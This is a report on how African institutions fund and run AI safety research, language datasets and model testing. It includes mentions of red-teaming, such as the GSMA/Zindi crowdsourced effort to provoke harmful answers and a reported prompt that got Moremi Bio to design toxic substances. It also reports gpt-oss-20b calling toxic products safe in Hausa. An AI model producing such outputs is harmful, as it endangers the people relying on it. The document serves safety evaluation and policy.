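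The Masakhane African Languages Hub receives far more applications than it funds. The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap* (2026) reported that the hub's 2025 pilot drew 93 applications from 22 countries and led to four grants. According to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026), a second call in January 2026 had three tracks: recorded speech in 18 languages, combined image, text and speech data in 40, and studies of how AI performs in real African settings. Only the last track comes close to monitoring. The third call drew more than 800 applications, of which the hub and its partners chose 26, or about 3%.

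### Safety and policy research in Cape Town

The University of Cape Town (UCT) and the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation, launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) fund the hub through their joint programme, AI4D. The hub is AI4D's twelfth university lab in sub-Saharan Africa and the first to focus on policy and governance, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*.

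The hub mainly offers training. *About the Hub*, published by the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, lists plans for fourth-year university courses, workshops on provoking harmful answers from models, quarterly hackathons and a curriculum on AI diplomacy for African policymakers. It also mentions a way for communities to report harm. The hub has research places for 15 Honours students, four Master's students and one doctoral student. Honours students usually finish within a year, so the hub may introduce many people to the subject but keep few long enough to lead a testing programme. It has also advertised a Master's fellowship for 2026 to 2028 to map harms from AI in Africa and the gaps in governing them.

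Research ICT Africa (RIA), a Cape Town think tank, has studied telecoms and internet policy since the 2000s. Its main AI project, Africa Just AI, is about governance. *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes four three-month fellowships for people who have a doctorate or are working towards one. Together, the fellowships are equivalent to one researcher working for a year.

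Several of these organisations contributed to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025), a white paper with 25 authors from 14 institutions. It found that only 26.8% of the African states it measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. It proposed an African AI safety institute, an annual African Union forum and an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages. It also stated that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute, although Kenya had joined the international network of such institutes nine months earlier. The discrepancy may reflect how little formal standing Kenya's institute had.

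Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa made a similar case at a webinar in September 2025. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) reports that he called for a safety institute that works across borders and for more openness about how companies and governments make decisions. At the same event, Darlington Akogo of the company minoHealth AI described prompting an AI system, Moremi Bio, to design toxic substances. African safety research therefore covers more than language, though local knowledge gives it the clearest advantage in language work.

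*AfriGuard* drew on the white paper and on Research ICT Africa's account of the webinar to define its ten categories of harm. It also drew on the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the two companies had some influence on what the test counts as harmful.

### Smaller groups and university teams

The Equiano Institute does both testing and policy work. Its researcher Jonas Kgomo co-wrote the papers on AfriGuard and Uhura, and Joanna Wiaterek, then at the institute, co-wrote the white paper. The ILINA Program, a Kenyan group, trains African researchers to work on the risks of advanced AI. Its founder, Cecil Abungu, also co-wrote the white paper. Segun and colleagues note that in 2025 Wiaterek, Abungu and Chinasa Okolo proposed a regional AI safety task force under the African AI Council.

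ILINA and UCT are partners in a Cape Town fellowship on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work together safely. According to Manifund's crowdfunding appeal *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, each fellow costs about $20,500. The organisers had money for six fellows, which they considered too few to build a useful professional network.

University teams do much of the technical work. Researchers at Bayero University in Kano, Nigeria, helped build AfriGuard. Four people at the Cameroon centre of the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS) and two with posts at Bayero co-wrote the August 2026 review of safety research, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*.

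| Group | Main work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Masakhane | Language data and tools, some safety testing | AfriGuard, Uhura, AfroBench |
| Cape Town safety hub | Training and policy | Courses, harm mapping |
| Research ICT Africa | Policy | Africa Just AI |
| Equiano Institute | Safety testing and policy | Work on AfriGuard and the white paper |
| ILINA Program | Training and policy | Cape Town fellowship |
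| Bayero and AIMS Cameroon | Language tools and safety research | Review of 50 safety studies |

These groups share many people. Jonathan Shock runs UCT's AI work, helps lead its safety hub and co-wrote the white paper. Samuel Segun, the white paper's first author, also worked on AfriGuard. Sumaya Nur Adan and Wiaterek worked on the white paper and later on the study that rated Kenya's independence in joint testing. This makes cooperation easy, but few people in the field could review a colleague's work independently. If two or three of them took other jobs, several projects would suffer at once.

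### Grants for language data

In February 2025, Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation estimated that making AI work in about 40 African languages would cost $50 million over four years (Cheney, 2025, *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*). That is about $312,500 per language per year. The Gates Foundation and donors from Germany, Britain and Canada pledged $10 million, a fifth of Brey's estimate.

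In September 2025 the Gates Foundation committed $4,998,785 over 40 months, or about $1.5 million a year, to Masakhane's foundation to develop language models and tools (Gates Foundation, *Masakhane Research Foundation*, 2025). Google's charitable arm, Google.org, gave Masakhane another $3 million for tools in more than 40 languages. *Google commits $37mln to AI in Africa* describes the larger package, which also included $25 million for forecasting hunger and helping farmers, and $1 million each for the University of Pretoria and Wits University in Johannesburg. These sums can't simply be added, because some may belong to the same pledge and Google had already committed part of its total.

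The Gates Foundation was also the main funder of African Next Voices, a data project with sites in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025), who work on it, say that Meta contributed too. The Lacuna Fund, which pays researchers to build labelled datasets, supported earlier Masakhane projects and AfriGuard. Tajuddeen Gwadabe, the hub's programme manager, oversaw more than $1 million from Lacuna, the German development agency GIZ and others before joining the hub.

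The hub's third call, LINGUA Africa, is a joint programme with Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* suggests these limits for each project, though it allows exceptions:

| Type of project | Cash | Computing credits |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Building models, tests or tools | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Using AI in a sector such as health | $250,000 | $400,000 |

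The 26 winners include a maternal health speech dataset in languages of Uganda and South Sudan, legal help for women in Malawi and a collection of Tanzanian Sign Language. The Nigerian group HausaNLP will adapt speech recognition to four Hausa dialects. Judging by the titles Microsoft lists, none of the projects concerns content moderation or monitoring AI for harm, but some could still help. For example, better speech recognition might let a platform that chose to use it detect Somali speech in a video, even if the caption is in English.

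### Grants for safety, evaluation and computing

AI4D is the largest programme in this field whose remit includes safety. Britain and Canada have put £58 million into it over five years, but it covers many kinds of AI for development. The table lists three of its grants and one from an earlier partnership between IDRC and Sweden's aid agency.

| Project | Amount | Length | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
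| Just AI Center, Research ICT Africa | CA$1.25 million | Part of a four-year programme | Legal and policy research |
| Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI | CA$1.98 million | 48 months | Advice to African developers and lessons on expanding their projects |
| Africa Compute Initiative | CA$8.37 million | 36 months | Computers for university AI research |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | Not published with the launch | – | Training, research and policy |

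The amounts come from AI4D, IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)* and IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative*.

Funders often use "monitoring" and "evaluation" to mean studying which projects work and how they can grow, rather than oversight. The ethics lab's "monitoring, evaluation and learning" will study how promising projects can grow. IDRC, the FCDO, Google.org and the charity Community Jameel have also put more than CA$5 million into an AI Evidence Alliance. The UK government describes its £1 million share as part of a $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org to support experiments on which AI tools work in Africa and Asia. Such an experiment might show that a chatbot improves farmers' harvests on average without anyone checking whether any of its Hausa answers are dangerous.

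Adan and colleagues found that all 12 African evaluation projects they studied ran on temporary resources. None had all three of a permanent team, its own computers and a mandate of several years to test AI used in Africa. Kenya's safety institute comes closest. A team with a two-year grant can find that a model gives bad medical advice in Twi, but it may not have the funding to check whether the next version still does.

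No African government is among the named funders of Masakhane's hub, LINGUA Africa or the Cape Town safety hub. Governments contribute indirectly through the public universities that employ researchers and house their equipment. But these universities have many other expenses, and Kenya's budget includes no money specifically for its AI strategy.

### What sustained monitoring might cost

A permanent testing team would be fairly cheap. Suppose it tested five chatbots four times a year in ten languages, with 1,000 prompts in each:

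5 × 4 × 10 × 1,000 = 200,000 answers a year

If three native speakers read every answer and took two minutes each, they would need

200,000 × 3 × 2 / 60 = 20,000 hours

At an assumed $10 an hour, this would cost $200,000. Engineers, a coordinator and access to the models might double that to $400,000 a year, about a quarter of what the Gates Foundation's grant to Masakhane provides each year. The team could save more by having an LLM grade most of the answers and people check a sample.

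These figures are rough and cover only chatbots. Testing how Facebook moderates Amharic would also require data that Meta does not release. Still, the figures suggest that the shortage of monitoring has more to do with what funders choose to support than with how much they spend in total. Funders may prefer a new dataset because it can be finished by a set date and anyone can use it, whereas a monitoring team must be paid every year and may have nothing new to report.

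### The GSMA and Zindi challenge

The GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, and Zindi, an African platform for data science competitions, invited the public to provoke harmful answers from language models in African languages. The GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* reports that 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attempts. After checking these, the organisers kept 4,216, or about one in ten, from 307 participants.

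Few universities could assemble 320 testers who speak African languages. A group this large also has more varied local knowledge than a team of three annotators per language. The result covers dangers ranging from bad medical advice to financial fraud, and the GSMA intends others to reuse it.

The competition's tests were unevenly distributed across languages, however. Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba account for 69% of them, while Amharic has 3.3%, or about 140, which is roughly 12 for each of a dozen kinds of harm. A competition attracts people from places where the platform is already popular, so it will tend to produce the least data for languages with the fewest data scientists. The organisers of another round could offer larger prizes for those languages.

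A competition also ends, and nobody who took part is employed to repeat the tests when a company updates its model. Published tests also become less useful once developers have trained on them. Running all 4,216 prompts again would take a day or two of computer time, but somebody would then have to read the answers in more than eight languages, write new tests and tell the companies what went wrong. The GSMA and Zindi have shown that there are people who can do this work, and a permanent team could recruit some of them.

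### How little safety research covers African languages

The August 2026 review gives the best measure of the research gap. Its researchers searched three large databases and found about 1,500 records on language models, safety and low-resource languages. Removing duplicates left 1,300, and filtering by date and keyword left 242. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged each paper against the researchers' criteria, which left 70, and the researchers chose the final 50. They also checked the papers Claude rejected and found none they needed.

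*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* discusses only three safety tests for African languages: Uhura, UbuntuGuard and LSR, which covers Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The review describes many more for South and Southeast Asia. One Southeast Asian dataset, SEALSBench, has about 266,000 prompts in nine languages, or nearly 30,000 per language. AfriGuard, which came out two months after the review, has about 2,000 per language, including training prompts.

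The review probably understates the amount of African research somewhat. It included only studies in English, so it would have missed work that researchers in Senegal or Cameroon published in French. It also left out TukaBench. A small, high-quality African dataset may also be more useful than its size suggests. In a Hindi study that the review describes, 40,000 carefully filtered training examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

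A well-funded local team in Singapore built LionGuard 2, a small moderation classifier for Singlish, the local mixture of English with other languages. It outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 tests. Machine-translated training data made it worse, whereas uncorrected translations helped in the Hausa study described earlier. Translated data may help when a model can hardly write the language and hurt once it can, but two studies are too few to settle this.

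The review also cites a 2025 experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which teaching a model a new language weakened its safety training, even when the new text was harmless. If the same happens with African languages, a grant to improve a model's Luganda could make the model less safe. Funders could check for this by paying for a safety test before and after the language training, which would cost much less than the data.

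### Access to computing

Only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need, according to a United Nations figure that Adan and colleagues cite. IrokoBench, a test of language models in African languages, used computing time from five short-term sources, each of which required a separate application. Companies also charge in dollars, so a fall in the naira or the shilling partway through a project can cut its testing budget.

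Commercial models also cost more to test in African languages. Companies charge for each piece the software breaks a text into, and many African languages need more pieces than English for the same content. If a Hausa prompt and its answer took twice as many pieces as the English versions, a team with a fixed budget could test only half as many prompts in Hausa.

A lack of computing power limits model training more than testing. Training a large model takes thousands of hours on expensive chips, but testing one can take an afternoon. More computing power would mainly help African researchers correct the open models they test.

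The largest project to provide AI computing power is at the University of Cape Town (UCT). In *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative*, the university announced in March 2026 that the shared computers should be running within a year. It expects about 100 users in the first year and 300 from at least five institutions by the end of the third. It will hire four more technical staff and build on a system that South African astronomers have used since 2015. Researchers with unreliable internet will be able to submit a job and collect the results when they are next online.

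A private effort also began in 2026. ITWeb Africa's *AISCA launches to close Africa’s AI compute gap* reports that Cassava Technologies, an African company, provided the first funding for a foundation in Kigali that plans to give researchers access to computing power.

### Researchers who work abroad

Many people with the right skills work outside Africa. The AfriGuard paper names 13 authors who belong to Masakhane. Five also list a university in Germany, Mexico, Britain or Spain, five list an institution in Africa, and three list only Masakhane. Both lead authors are at Saarland University in Germany. The August 2026 review has 12 authors, four of whom work only at universities or institutes in Europe or the United States.

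These numbers suggest that this research depends heavily on posts in richer countries. A paid doctorate in Germany offers several years of security and access to good computers, whereas a fellowship in Cape Town may last three months. The numbers aren't a rate of emigration, because an address doesn't show where someone comes from, why they moved or whether they plan to return.

Researchers abroad still work on African languages, and AfriGuard might not exist without them. But they train students in Saarbrücken or London instead of Kano, and are less available to a Kenyan official who needs advice on a failing system. Visa rules also make it hard for Africans to attend training outside Africa, which is one reason to run fellowships in Cape Town.

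Uyi Stewart of Data.org, a non-profit that supports data science, told Cheney that without trained specialists in Africa, language datasets may mainly serve the big technology companies. UCT's fourth-year courses could eventually help train those specialists. Whether graduates stay will depend on whether anyone in Africa offers them permanent jobs in safety testing.

### Cuts in foreign aid since 2025

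The United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. USAID was one of the donors that pledged the $10 million for African languages, and it was also a partner in the computing project. IDRC still describes the project as partly a collaboration with USAID, but the University of Cape Town's announcement in March 2026 named only Britain and Canada. It is unclear whether the project lost any money.

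Britain announced in February 2025 that it would cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. The FCDO helps fund the Cape Town safety hub, the computing project and Masakhane's hub, so a cut to its AI programme would affect much of the field. All three have announced new work since the decision, so there is little sign of such a cut so far. The risk will be greater when the current grants end, mostly between 2028 and 2029.

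If governments give less, the groups will probably rely more on Google, Microsoft and the Gates Foundation. Google and Microsoft sell the kind of AI systems that need testing.

### Whether money from AI companies compromises scrutiny

Adan and colleagues cite research on how people who depend on a company's computers or money may avoid findings that could jeopardise future support, even if the company never asks them to. This concern could apply to Uhura, whose researchers tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic using free credits from OpenAI. Several of them also worked for a model developer.

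In one case, company funding did not prevent critical findings. AfriGuard, which Google.org supported, reported that Google's guard model ShieldGemma performed poorly in African languages and that Google's chatbots were less safe than OpenAI's. AfriGuard named the products it criticised, whereas the government safety institutes that tested two models in Kiswahili did not reveal which was which.

A company's influence on what researchers study may matter more. LINGUA Africa gives priority to farming, education, health, finance and public services, and its winners proposed projects to match. A group that wanted to measure how many harmful videos YouTube misses in Amharic would have had trouble fitting its project into any of these areas. There is no evidence that Google or Microsoft meant to steer researchers away from their own products, and the Gates Foundation, which has no social network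 to protect, has similar priorities. But these priorities could affect the choice of topics in the same way as a deliberate attempt to steer researchers.

Up to $400,000 of the $650,000 available to the largest LINGUA projects comes as credits for using Microsoft's and Google's computers. These credits tie a team to the provider and usually expire, whereas cash can pay for annotators in Addis Ababa or for testing a competitor's model.

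Refusing company money would leave many groups with almost nothing, and governments have interests of their own. For example, an IDRC employee co-wrote the white paper that called for more African safety research, shortly before IDRC began to fund some at UCT. It would be more practical to give companies less control over the money. They could pay several years in advance, in cash, into a fund that also has other donors, and let African researchers choose which models to test and what to publish. Masakhane's hub already combines money from companies, foundations and governments, so it could run such a fund if it kept these grants separate from programmes like LINGUA, where the companies help select the winners.

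### Whether datasets lead to corrections

Even a well-funded, independent test does not by itself get a problem fixed. The August 2026 review recounts that in 2025 the researcher Isa Inuwa-Dutse published examples in Hausa of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b recommending toxic local products as safe for people. He had the knowledge to find the problem and the evidence to show it, but no African law obliged OpenAI to answer him. Facebook's partners in Ethiopia were in much the same position and had less time.

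On this view, funders are paying for the wrong thing. LINGUA Africa requires its projects to release their data under open licences, so Google, Microsoft and OpenAI can use it for free to improve their products. The companies do not have to disclose whether they have done so, or whether the products are now safe in Hausa.

But a company that trains on better Hausa data may well fix errors that nobody has reported, and speakers benefit whether or not the company admits this. Open data also allow African developers to repair open models themselves. A Gates Foundation grantee in South Africa was building an HIV chatbot for girls and young women when it found that language models did not recognise a common local word for a sexually transmitted disease in men. Because the grantee controlled the chatbot, it could address the problem without waiting for the model's developer.

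If Kenya or Nigeria passed a law requiring chatbots to be safe in local languages, a regulator would need tests like AfriGuard to prove that a company had broken it. Such tests take years to build, so it makes sense to start before the law exists.

For the largest commercial systems, the objection is still largely right, because a test can show that ChatGPT or Facebook fails in a language but can't make the company respond. Google and Microsoft, which both fund research and own such systems, could promise as a condition of their own grants to answer in public within 60 days whenever a project they support reports a serious failure in one of their products, and to say what they have changed. Meta already answers the Oversight Board's recommendations in public. Mobile operators also have some influence. If the GSMA's members asked for results on its 4,216 tests before offering customers a chatbot,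 developers would have a commercial reason to improve those results.
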